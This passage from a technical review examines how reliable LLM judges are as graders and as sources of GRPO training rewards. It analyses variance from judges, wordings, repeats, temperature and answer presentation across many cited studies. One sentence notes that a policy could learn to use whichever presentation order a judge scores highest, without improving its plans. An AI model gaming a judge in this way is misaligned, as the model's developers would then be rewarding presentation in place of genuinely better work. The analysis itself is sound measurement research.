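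MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, needs no judge because a program checks the answers. Here the wordings were phrasings of the question, and three tested models took the place of the judges. Differences in difficulty among the 200 questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance, and differences in which questions each model got right accounted for another 20.6%. Wording alone accounted for 0.5%. Messing's method added more questions first, then more wordings once the questions ran out. This halved the error in estimated accuracy compared with using a single wording at the same cost.

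Only one of the four datasets allowed a comparison of judges with people, because nine people had assessed which country each of its 50 responses about state institutions favoured. A single combination of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, with a range of 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80%, which beat 73% of the single combinations. The other combinations did as well or better, but a developer could not have identified them without the human labels. Disagreement between settings also helped to flag items on which the judges were more likely to differ from people. The judges matched the majority on every item in the third of the dataset with the least variation, but on only 54.6% of verdicts in the third with the most.

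A small pilot was enough to identify the largest component of error for both scales. Messing reanalyzed 30 of the 150 political items with three wordings and five repeats, using about a thirteenth of the original calls. The pilot's forecast of the full design's error variance was within 5.8% for pairs but 25.5% too low for ratings. Because the pilot reused part of the full dataset, this is a weaker test than a pilot on new items.

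### Essays scored by people and by models

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared human and AI scoring of the writing section of AP Chinese, an American exam that can earn school pupils college credit. Thirty college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two email replies. Two experienced exam raters and seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each of the 120 texts an overall score from 0 to 6. The models received the official rubric and sample answers. Each scored every text, which yields these variance components:

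| Component | People, stories | Models, stories | People, emails | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Task | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.000 |
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Student×task | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Student×rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Task×rater | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Student×task×rater and chance | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

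The models differed less than the people in overall strictness but disagreed much more about which texts were better. Adding the student×rater component to the last row gives about 0.41 for the models on both kinds of task, roughly three times the human figure. With two raters and two tasks of each kind, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. The study had no repeated calls, so it can't show how much of the models' disagreement was chance. The estimates of individual components are also rough, because there were only 30 students and two tasks of each kind.

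For emails, the average of one person and two models was less reliable than the average of one person and one model, because the second model reduced the person's weight from a half to a third. Adding a judge can therefore make an average less reliable when judges differ in quality, unless the developer adjusts the weights.

In assessments with trained human raters, the choice of task has often affected scores far more than the choice of rater. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analyzed practical tests in which pupils did experiments or solved open-ended mathematics problems. The interaction between person and task made up 82%, 49% and 48% of the variance in three sets of school data, and 60% and 55% in two sets from the US military. All the components involving raters were zero or negligible. One trained rater was enough, but a reliability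 of 0.80 required 8 to 23 tasks in the school data.

Part of this variation came from the occasion rather than the task. In one of the science studies, 26 pupils did the same two experiments in May and October. The largest variance component, at 59%, was the interaction between pupil, task and occasion, meaning that a pupil might do better on one experiment in May and on the other in October. The same researchers later concluded in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* that this instability accounted for part of what had looked like a pure task effect.

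### Why the results differ

In the studies of AI judges, disagreement about particular answers is a bigger problem than differences in wording, and often bigger than differences in overall strictness. The percentages vary widely, partly because some answers are easier to judge than others. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that judges contributed only 0.2% of the variance in exam scores when they had a rubric. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained, and the judges disagreed more without that answer. Judges have more room to disagree when deciding whether a refusal is safe enough than when comparing an exam answer with an official answer.

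The rating scale and the base rate also affect the results. A rating from 1 to 5 can record small differences between answers that a yes-no verdict cannot. When 94% of verdicts are the same, most items contribute almost no variance, and a few borderline cases determine the result. The same would happen with rubric criteria that nearly every rollout meets.

The percentages also depend on how much the answers differ, so a judge's share of the variance can change from one dataset to another.

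### From these scores to rewards

Most of these studies examine how well scores measure a student or estimate a benchmark average. GRPO compares rollouts for one task prompt, which changes which components count as error. If a student does well on one email and badly on the other, an exam board treats that student×task variation as error, but in a GRPO group it is signal because the judge should detect the quality of each particular answer.

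The May and October experiments are an even closer analogy, since a group of rollouts resembles one pupil's repeated attempts at one task. The 59% of variance that made it hard to rank pupils would be signal in a GRPO group. The estimates of Shavelson and colleagues imply that a single rater could distinguish a pupil's attempts at the same task with a reliability of about 0.93. This estimate comes from only 26 pupils and two raters, but it shows that raters can score work accurately even when the scores don't rank people reliably.

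In data from Sunkavalli, the strictest and most lenient of twelve judges were 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences in strictness made up 16.7% of the variance, more than the 14.3% from judges' disagreement about particular essays. GRPO would remove the variance from strictness if the same judges scored the whole group, but it would leave the variance from disagreement about particular essays.

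The published components are enough to calculate a generalizability coefficient for ranking answers with one judge, one wording and one call. The last two columns give the error components as shares of the variance that affects rankings.

| Scores | Answers compared | Eρ² | Answer×judge | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety verdicts | Across task prompts | 0.22 | 45% | 29% |
| Messing, political ratings | Across task prompts | 0.75 | 13% | 9% |
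| Song and colleagues, stories | Within one task | 0.54 | 46% with chance | – |
| Song and colleagues, emails | Within one task | 0.65 | 35% with chance | – |
| Sunkavalli, essays | Within one topic | 0.72 | 18% | 10% |

The last three rows are closest to GRPO because they compare answers to the same task. The safety figure of 0.22 could be too low or too high for a GRPO group. Differences between items that come from the task prompts would cancel, which reduces the signal, but some of the item×judge interaction would cancel too. For example, a judge that is especially strict about violent requests marks down every answer to such a request. Messing's four answers per task prompt would let an analyst separate these parts, but the published model has no term for the task prompt.

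Even the within-task figures probably overstate the reliability to expect in training. Many different students wrote the essays, whereas a single policy writes all the rollouts in a group. If the rollouts differed half as much as Sunkavalli's essays, measured by standard deviation, and the judges' errors stayed the same, reliability would fall from 0.72 to 0.39. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise states that judge noise does harm in GRPO when it is large relative to the true differences in reward within the group.

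Messing advises adding items, which makes a benchmark average more precise. That advice does not apply to GRPO training, because adding rollouts to a group does not make the judge's score for any of them more accurate. Messing's finding about judges still holds in direction, because an interaction between answer and judge remains after GRPO subtracts the group mean. How much a second judge would help in a particular training run depends on variance components that nobody has measured for that run.

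### The missing study of training rewards

No published G-study appears to cross judge, criterion, wording and occasion on rollouts from a training run. Messing's safety study has no separate criteria, and Sunkavalli's variance components are for total scores. Song and colleagues also analyzed scores for task completion, delivery and language use, and the models disagreed about each roughly as much as about the overall score. But they ran a separate analysis for each criterion, which doesn't show how much the choice of criteria affects rankings.

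The nearest design is in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), where Hardy and Kim had 16 language models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of mathematics lessons, under several instructions. The study crossed judge, criterion, instruction and transcript, but it had no repeats, and some instructions differed in strategy as well as phrasing. Hardy and Kim also analyzed a different quantity, the squared gap between a model's rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. The interaction between judge, criterion and transcript accounted for 19% of the variation in that gap, and the interaction between judge and transcript for almost none. This suggests that a judge's errors can depend heavily on the criterion, but a developer can't use these percentages to forecast the noise in a reward.

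Work on rollouts has been narrower or has used other methods. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeated one judge's verdicts on ten solutions and found 98.3% agreement, but this measures only variation between occasions. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a different measurement model to verdicts on rollouts. It infers an answer's quality from the criteria it meets and the properties of each criterion, but does not divide the error among judges, wordings and occasions.

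A full study would be feasible. With 50 task prompts, eight rollouts per prompt, eight criteria, three judges, three wordings and two calls, it would need 57,600 verdicts, slightly more than Messing's safety experiment. It would probably cost more than $12, because Messing limited each reply to 16 tokens (a few words at most), and a judge that reasons before each verdict writes far more. The rollouts should come from several stages of training, since the policy's answers may become more alike as it improves.

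## Experiments that repeat or reword a single judgment

Until someone runs a full study of training rewards, smaller experiments can measure one source of noise at a time. In the simplest kind, researchers send the same judge identical input several times. Any difference between the verdicts is occasion noise, the residual e in the variance model. In another kind, they reword an answer without changing its content.

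### What repeated calls leave out

A repeat experiment can't detect an error that the judge makes every time. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of error with the variation between repeats, on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same outputs ten times, each output's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05. When three different judges scored the same outputs, the standard deviation between judges was 0.10 to 0.22, depending on what they were assessing.

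Part of that gap came from differences in overall strictness, which GRPO would remove. But the judges also ranked the outputs differently, with average rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.68. For example, when checking whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o Mini rejected a causal claim unless the source stated the link outright, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference.

A judge can be very repeatable and still obviously biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. Of the 16 judges tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, choosing the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

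### Two very different repeat results

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times on each of three tasks, at a temperature of 0.6. In the first task, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In the second, they rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In the third, they read two chatbot conversations and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table gives each judge's agreement with itself on the first and third tasks.

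| Judge | Summary consistent or not | Better conversation or tie |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the verdicts were shuffled at random. This corrects for chance agreement, which can be high. If 95% of all verdicts are the same, two raters who choose at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time.

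For repeated yes-no verdicts, alpha also has a simple meaning in the variance model. Two calls about one answer disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the judge's chance of answering yes. Two shuffled verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of yes verdicts. Half of the first quantity, averaged over answers, is the residual variance, and half of the second is the total variance, so

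alpha ≈ 1 − σ²(e) / total variance

Chance therefore accounted for about two thirds of the variance in Llama's verdicts on summaries and about a fifth in Qwen's. The rest includes each judge's stable errors and real differences between summaries.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports a much better result for a judge that assigned training rewards. GPT-OSS-20B judged ten fixed solutions to mathematics problems ten times each, returning all the verdicts on a solution in one call. Repeated verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983. This is raw agreement, but correcting for chance doesn't explain the gap, because alpha would be about 0.97 if half the verdicts were positive and about 0.91 if nine in ten were the same. The implied residual variance is 0.0085, far below the 0.060 in the invented example, although ten solutions are a small sample.

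Two of the researchers judged 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. The same judge matched them on 89.3% of the items, so it disagreed with people about six times as often as it disagreed with itself.

### Why repeatability differs

The two studies required different kinds of verdict. A typical item in the mathematics rubrics is whether the solution correctly expands a product to a stated expression, which a judge can check against one line of the solution. Choosing the better of two conversations means weighing many qualities at once, and allowing ties adds another boundary between verdicts. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Repeatability also varies by criterion within a single task. In the summary ratings, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen repeated their ratings well on coherence and consistency but poorly on fluency.

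Alpha also depended on the judge, ranging from 0.33 to 0.79 on the same summaries. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried adding ten worked examples to the judge instruction, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and doing both together, but no judge's alpha changed by more than 0.02.

Verdicts also tend to be less stable when answers are harder to judge. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, and on the harder JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct. The judges' average repeatability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.988 to 0.915, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.98. The two sets differ in more than difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive.

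Finally, researchers differ in what they report. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. A model's average score moved by at most 0.0017 between runs, but 10% to 14% of individual answers did not get the same score in all five. Averaging over thousands of answers hides these changes, but GRPO uses the individual scores.

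### Rewriting the answer

In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Lulu Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges react to how an answer is presented when its content stays the same. The answers were travel plans for groups whose members wanted different things. The researchers took five real requests, adapted each to groups of two, three, five and eight people, and wrote a good, a medium and a poor plan for each version, 60 plans in all.

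They then produced 55 variants of each plan, five for each of 11 kinds of change. Some changes were mechanical, such as reordering the sections about each traveller or turning prose into bullet points. For others, a language model paraphrased the plan or moved the passages about travellers who got less of what they wanted. A structured record of the plan's facts constrained these rewrites so that prices, times and satisfied requirements would not change. Three judges scored every variant from 1 to 10 at temperature zero, and scored each unchanged plan five times.

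For medium and good plans for eight people, the variance between variants was 2.64 times the variance between exact repeats, but the judges differed a great deal. The table averages the published variances for these medium and good plans.

| Judge | Exact repeats | Variants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.00 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.37 |

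Gemini returned identical scores for identical input, so all of its variance came from presentation. The other two judges' scores varied between identical calls even at temperature zero. The design called for one score per variant, so their variance between variants includes this chance variation, which the last column subtracts. Excluding Gemini lowers the ratio of variants to repeats from 2.64 to about 1.5. Each figure in the table is based on only ten plans.

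The effect can be large. One plan was for a weekend trip by a photographer, a person with limited mobility, and a person who wanted to see popular sights. Changing only the order in which the plan covered them moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 over five orders, though some of that range may be due to chance.

The variance between variants grew with group size for medium and good plans, from 0.59 for two people to 1.10 for eight. It did not grow for poor plans, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale. Zheng and colleagues attribute the growth to changes in how a plan presents the travellers. Their breakdown supports this only weakly, because ordinary paraphrases produced a variance of 0.84 for groups of eight, close to the 0.85 from reordering the travellers and the 0.93 from reversing how the plan explained its trade-offs.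 Low-level formatting produced a smaller variance of 0.52.

The experiment assumes that a person would give all 55 variants the same score. That is reasonable when only the bullet style changes. But moving a passage about an unmet need could make a plan clearer or less clear, so a judge might be right to score it differently.

The presentation of an answer is a separate facet from the wording of the judge instruction, which accounted for under 5% of the variance in Messing's safety study. A developer can score any rollout under several judge instructions, but each rollout comes with only one presentation. Repeating the call or rewording the instruction doesn't change that presentation, so a G-study on unchanged rollouts would count its effect as part of the rollout's quality or of the judge's preference for that rollout. In training, the policy could also learn to use whichever order the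 judge scores highest, without planning better trips.

### Scoring formats and drifting weights

Zheng and colleagues also had Gemini score the plans in other formats. In the direct format, the judge considers five aspects and then gives one overall score. In the rubric format, it scores five dimensions separately, and a program combines the scores with fixed weights. In the checklist format, it answers yes-no questions, including three about each traveller. In the decomposed format, it rates how well the plan serves each traveller and also gives each traveller a weight. The researchers then recalculated the decomposed scores with equal weights. Since Gemini's scores did not vary between repeats, all the variance below comes from presentation.

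| Format | Variance, 2 people | Variance, 8 people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Rubric with fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Checklist | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| Decomposed, judge's weights | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Decomposed, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The checklist, which most resembles a rubric of yes-no criteria, was the least stable format at both sizes. With eight travellers, the observed variance of its score was 2.22. A checklist of that size has at least 24 questions, and if every answer were an independent coin toss, the variance would be at most about 0.84. So many answers must have changed together, which is consistent with the shared error that arises when one call returns all the verdicts.

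A format that gives every plan nearly the same score would also look stable, so low variance alone doesn't make a format better. A fair comparison would consider these variances relative to the gap between each format's scores for good and medium plans.

The decomposed format reveals changes in the judge's weights. The travellers and their requests are the same in every variant, so their weights should be too. In one variant of a plan for five people, Gemini rated the travellers' satisfaction at 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6, and weighted them 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. Its average weights over all variants of the plan were about 0.13, 0.14, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.26. Compared with these averages, the variant's weights favour the two least satisfied travellers, which lowers the score from about 4.4 to 3.7 for the same satisfaction ratings.

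The score shift is the sum, over travellers, of each weight's change multiplied by that traveller's satisfaction. Because the weights add up to 1, their changes add up to zero, so the shift is zero if everyone is equally satisfied. The shift is largest when a plan serves some people well and others badly, so consistent weighting matters most for those plans.

For groups of eight, the average shift was 14% of the standard deviation of the scores, and one shift in twenty exceeded about 38%. That standard deviation is the spread among rewritten versions of one plan, so the percentages don't show how the shifts compare with real differences between rollouts. Zheng and colleagues still present the shifts as a threat to GRPO's rankings, and derive a formula for how often judge noise gives an advantage the wrong sign. Drifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance, and most of the instability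 was in the satisfaction ratings.

Fixing the weights in advance is still an easy improvement, and the weights can be unequal. For eight people, unequal weights calculated from the request before scoring gave variances of 0.73 to 0.78, close to the 0.72 for equal weights. Rubric rewards that add up separate verdicts already have fixed weights, but the version from Gunjal and colleagues in which the judge weighs the criteria itself is susceptible to this kind of drift.

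### What temperature zero hides

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its next word. At temperature 1 the model draws words according to their probabilities, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call the output at zero "fixed randomness" because it is still only one of the judge's possible outputs. They repeated each judgment 100 times with three small judges. Reliability was 1 at temperature zero, where the outputs were identical, and between 0.42 and 0.80 at the other settings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 did not consistently improve reliability.

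Suppose a judge that replies with a single word would return "met" with probability 0.6 for rollout A and 0.4 for rollout B. At temperature zero, A always gets 1 and B always gets 0. The repeats agree perfectly, but a small difference in probability has become the largest possible difference in verdict. Variation that was in the residual e is now in pcj, the judge's consistent deviation on one criterion in one rollout. A small change in presentation could reverse both verdicts.

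Temperature zero is still a reasonable choice for a single call. If the target is the judge's average verdict on A, 0.6, a fixed verdict of 1 has a squared error of 0.16, while one random verdict has an average squared error of 0.24. Averaging two random verdicts reduces that to 0.12. In a clearer case, with a probability of 0.9, it takes ten random calls to beat the fixed verdict. However, temperature zero removes most of the benefit of making more than one call.

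Results on summaries are roughly consistent with this. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three random runs matched human labels better than a run without sampling, by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The run without sampling was only 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than a single random run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs, although they conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy.

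Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. Dalerci and colleagues set GPT-4o Mini to temperature zero with a fixed random seed and still got different scores, and OpenAI does not promise identical outputs. In Sunkavalli's data, a temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Lowering it to zero changed each judge's average severity by at most 9 points out of 1,000, so the large differences in severity between judges remained.

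Temperature has little effect on inconsistency from other causes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested a small Qwen3 judge at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. A measure of how often the judge contradicted itself about a pair of answers stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 on hard pairs and at about 0.13 on easy pairs.

A higher temperature matters less when the answers are far apart. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports five scores at three temperatures for each of 30 answers, which came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy. The typical standard deviation of an answer's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between the average scores and the answers' true levels stayed near 0.88. Rollouts from one policy may be much closer together, and then noise of the same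 size could change their order.

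## Tests of reliability coefficients against known answers

Repeated and reworded judgments show how much a judge's scores vary, but not how often they are wrong. To measure that, researchers need gold labels, which are verdicts or scores they already accept as correct. They can also use gold labels to check whether judges that do well on the statistics developers use to vet them are accurate.

### A reliability of 0.52 for a perfect judge

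Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions so that the correct verdict on every claim was known in advance. Each question had a checklist of ten claims. Each answer contained a random selection of them, and a distractor (a sentence on the same topic with different content) replaced about two thirds of the missing ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims each answer made. In one error, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve, which the answer never mentions. The software could not read the judge's verdicts on 30 answers, which left 180 answers to 13 questions.

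Zhu calculated Kuder–Richardson formula 20 (KR-20), a measure of internal consistency. It is the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-no verdicts:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of f(1 − f) / variance of the totals)

Here f is the share of answers that meet a criterion, and f(1 − f) is the variance of the verdicts on it. If the criteria were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of these variances, and KR-20 would be 0. If answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, the totals vary more and KR-20 rises. In the variance model, KR-20 is the Eρ² of a single judge call with random, equally weighted criteria. For the four acidosis rollouts, KR-20 is 0.19, the same value as from the analysis of variance.

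KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold verdicts. A developer who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability might reject the judge, but a judge that never erred would also have scored 0.52. The coefficient is low because of the answers and the checklist, where meeting some criteria only weakly predicts meeting the rest.

The near-perfect match between the two coefficients is partly a coincidence. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts, and if its errors had been independent, they would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average. But the errors clustered within answers, and errors that recur within an answer look like a difference in quality, as with halo effects. With only 13 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the coefficients runs from −0.073 to +0.074, so the data don't rule out a modest effect of judge error.

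### Range restriction

In a simulation, Zhu then varied how much the answers differed. Each simulated answer had its own probability of including a claim, drawn from a range centred on 0.5. The spread is the width of this range, so a spread of 0.2 runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and a spread of 0.8 runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the average KR-20 at three rates of judge error.

| Spread | No errors | 4.72% errors | 20% errors |
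|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.068 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.457 |

At the real judge's error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the answers. Measurement specialists call this range restriction. Reliability falls when the things measured differ less, even if each measurement is just as accurate.

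The variance model reproduces these figures. With spread s, the answers' true probabilities have variance s²/12. A judge that reverses a random share e of verdicts shrinks the differences between answers by a factor of 1 − 2e, so

σ²(p) = (1 − 2e)² × s²/12

A single verdict has a total variance of 0.25, because half the claims are present on average. All of that variance except σ²(p) is error, and averaging over ten criteria divides the error by ten. At an error rate of 4.72%, a spread of 0.8 gives a σ²(p) of 0.0437 and a coefficient of 0.68, while a spread of 0.2 gives a σ²(p) of 0.0027 and a coefficient of 0.10.

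Rollouts from a single policy may have a spread near the narrow end of this table. At a spread of 0.2, even a perfect judge would reach only 0.11, so a better judge could hardly raise the coefficient. Most of the error in the coefficient comes from treating the ten criteria as a sample. If they were the whole target, the same model implies a reliability of about 0.84 at the same spread for the judge with 4.72% errors, and 0.93 at a spread of 0.8. Before blaming a low coefficient on the judge, a developer needs to know the spread of the rollouts and whether the coefficient treats the criteria as a sample.

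### Accuracy at a pass mark

Some developers use a judge to keep only the answers that score above a pass mark. Generalizability theory has a version of the dependability coefficient for such decisions, Φ(λ), where λ is the pass mark. It lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to mistake for the probability of a correct decision. Zhu compared it with the judge's actual accuracy.

| Claims needed to pass | Judge's accuracy | Φ(λ), judge's verdicts | Φ(λ), gold verdicts |
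|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 |

The gold verdicts have an accuracy of 1 by definition, yet their Φ(λ) is between 0.54 and 0.68. Φ(λ) is the average squared distance between universe scores and the pass mark, divided by the same average for observed scores, which are single verdicts averaged over the checklist. If an answer deserves 0.8, receives 1.0, and needs 0.5 to pass, the decision is correct, but the excess of 0.2 still counts as error in Φ(λ).

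Livingston–Lewis accuracy, another statistic that needs no gold labels, does estimate a probability, but it is the probability that a verdict matches the one the answer would deserve on a wider set of criteria, of which the checklist is only a sample. Even the gold verdicts therefore had an estimated accuracy of only 0.75 to 0.85.

Comparing the verdicts directly with the gold labels was more informative. The judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of absent claims and wrongly rejected 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might prevent many of the errors. The claim listed first had an error rate of 14.4%, three times the average.

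At these rates, an answer with three of the ten claims would gain about 0.73 undeserved points on average, and one with eight claims about 0.21. In training, GRPO would remove the average leniency, and its division by the standard deviation would largely restore the narrowed gap between weaker and stronger answers, but which rollouts got the extra credit would still depend on chance. A realistic rubric would probably produce more errors, because the answers in this test repeated the claims word for word. Counting every unreadable verdict as wrong would raise the error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%.

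### Ranking answers to the same task prompt

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested whether this correlation predicts how well a judge chooses the best of several answers. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt from variants of Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100.

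GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each task prompt's average from both sets of scores. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21.0% of the possible gain, where 0% is a random pick and 100% is always picking the best answer. That answer was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for chance.

The two correlations differ because most of the variation was between task prompts: 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of agreement between and within task prompts. With these shares, the within-prompt part contributes

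0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which task prompts received better answers overall. GRPO removes that part when it subtracts the group mean, so the relevant figure is the within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Landesberg ran no training and draws this connection to GRPO only by analogy, but it follows from the formula for the advantage. The reference scores are imperfect, so GPT-5 may rank answers somewhat better than 0.27 suggests.

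Ties made the ranking worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same task prompt tied. Tied rollouts get equal advantages under GRPO, and if a whole group ties, the advantages are all zero. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result for rewards that combine a judge's score with a test of whether a solution works. If the judge gives every rollout in the group the same score, only the test affects their ranking, even though such a judge would be perfectly repeatable.

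Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the gain captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. But judges did worse when they compared all six pairs among four answers than when they scored each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the gain instead of 26.2%, and GPT-5 captured 68.6% instead of 79.8%. These follow-ups covered only 100 and 40 task prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is far above its 21.0% in the main test, so these figures can vary greatly between samples.

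Range restriction also affects these results. Adding a deliberately bad fifth answer to each task prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at ranking the original four. In a comparison of five judges on 500 task prompts, GPT-5.2 did best, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and 69.4% of the gain captured. GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.47 and captured 43.6%.

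In a small pilot, a single model wrote all four answers, which is closer to the conditions of GRPO. GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70, but its within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and it captured 2.2% of the gain. These results are only a rough indication, because the pilot had 24 task prompts and used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference.

### A threshold for judges

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a model from exam research to assess seven judges. Item response theory estimates a person's ability from the questions they answer correctly. Choi and colleagues put the judged text in the person's place and four versions of the judge instruction in the place of the questions. One version was the original, and the others had typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The probability of a score of at least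 k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the text's estimated quality, α is how sharply that version separates good texts from bad, and β is the quality at which a score of k or higher becomes more likely than not. They then calculated

marginal reliability = variance of the estimates of θ / (that variance + average uncertainty about each θ)

They followed psychometric convention in treating values above 0.7 as acceptable. They wrote that a low value suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

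Zhu objects that the numerator depends on how much the judged texts differ. If the texts are nearly equal in quality, a capable judge can score below 0.7. For example, all seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. They may have been unable to judge this, but their scores could also be low if nearly all the replies were understandable, or because the scale had only two levels.

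Another result from Choi and colleagues supports Zhu's objection. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of replies, its reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale, so the coefficient does not measure a fixed ability of the judge. Comparing judges on the same texts and scale avoids much of this problem, but a judge with clustered errors could still get a higher coefficient than a more accurate one.

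High reliability did not guarantee agreement with people either. The judges' image ratings had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96 but almost no correlation with people's ratings. The estimate of θ comes from one judge at a time, so any error the judge makes under all four versions becomes part of the estimated quality. Choi and colleagues anticipate this problem and require a comparison with human ratings after the reliability test.

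### Judges that depart from their own rubric

A reliable overall score may also reflect something other than the rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judges compared pairs of chatbot answers on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. In each reply, a judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tested how well the five ratings predicted that verdict, allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria.

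The ratings left 26.2% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and 44.6% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 70.8% with reasoning and about 90% without. Part of this variance may not reflect a flaw in the judging, because the judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of request, and a single formula for all requests can't fit weights that change. The researchers also recorded unreadable verdicts as ties, which weakens the fit. These judges are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Like drifting weights, unexplained variance is mainly a problem for rewards in which the judge weighs the criteria itself.

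The judges also failed to keep the criteria apart, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs. Feuer and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha for each criterion using the benchmark's questions as the items, so alpha measured whether the same chatbots scored well from question to question. They combined it with measures of how distinct the criteria were, because a judge that rated safety and style by the same general impression could have a high alpha on both.

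### Shared bias as signal

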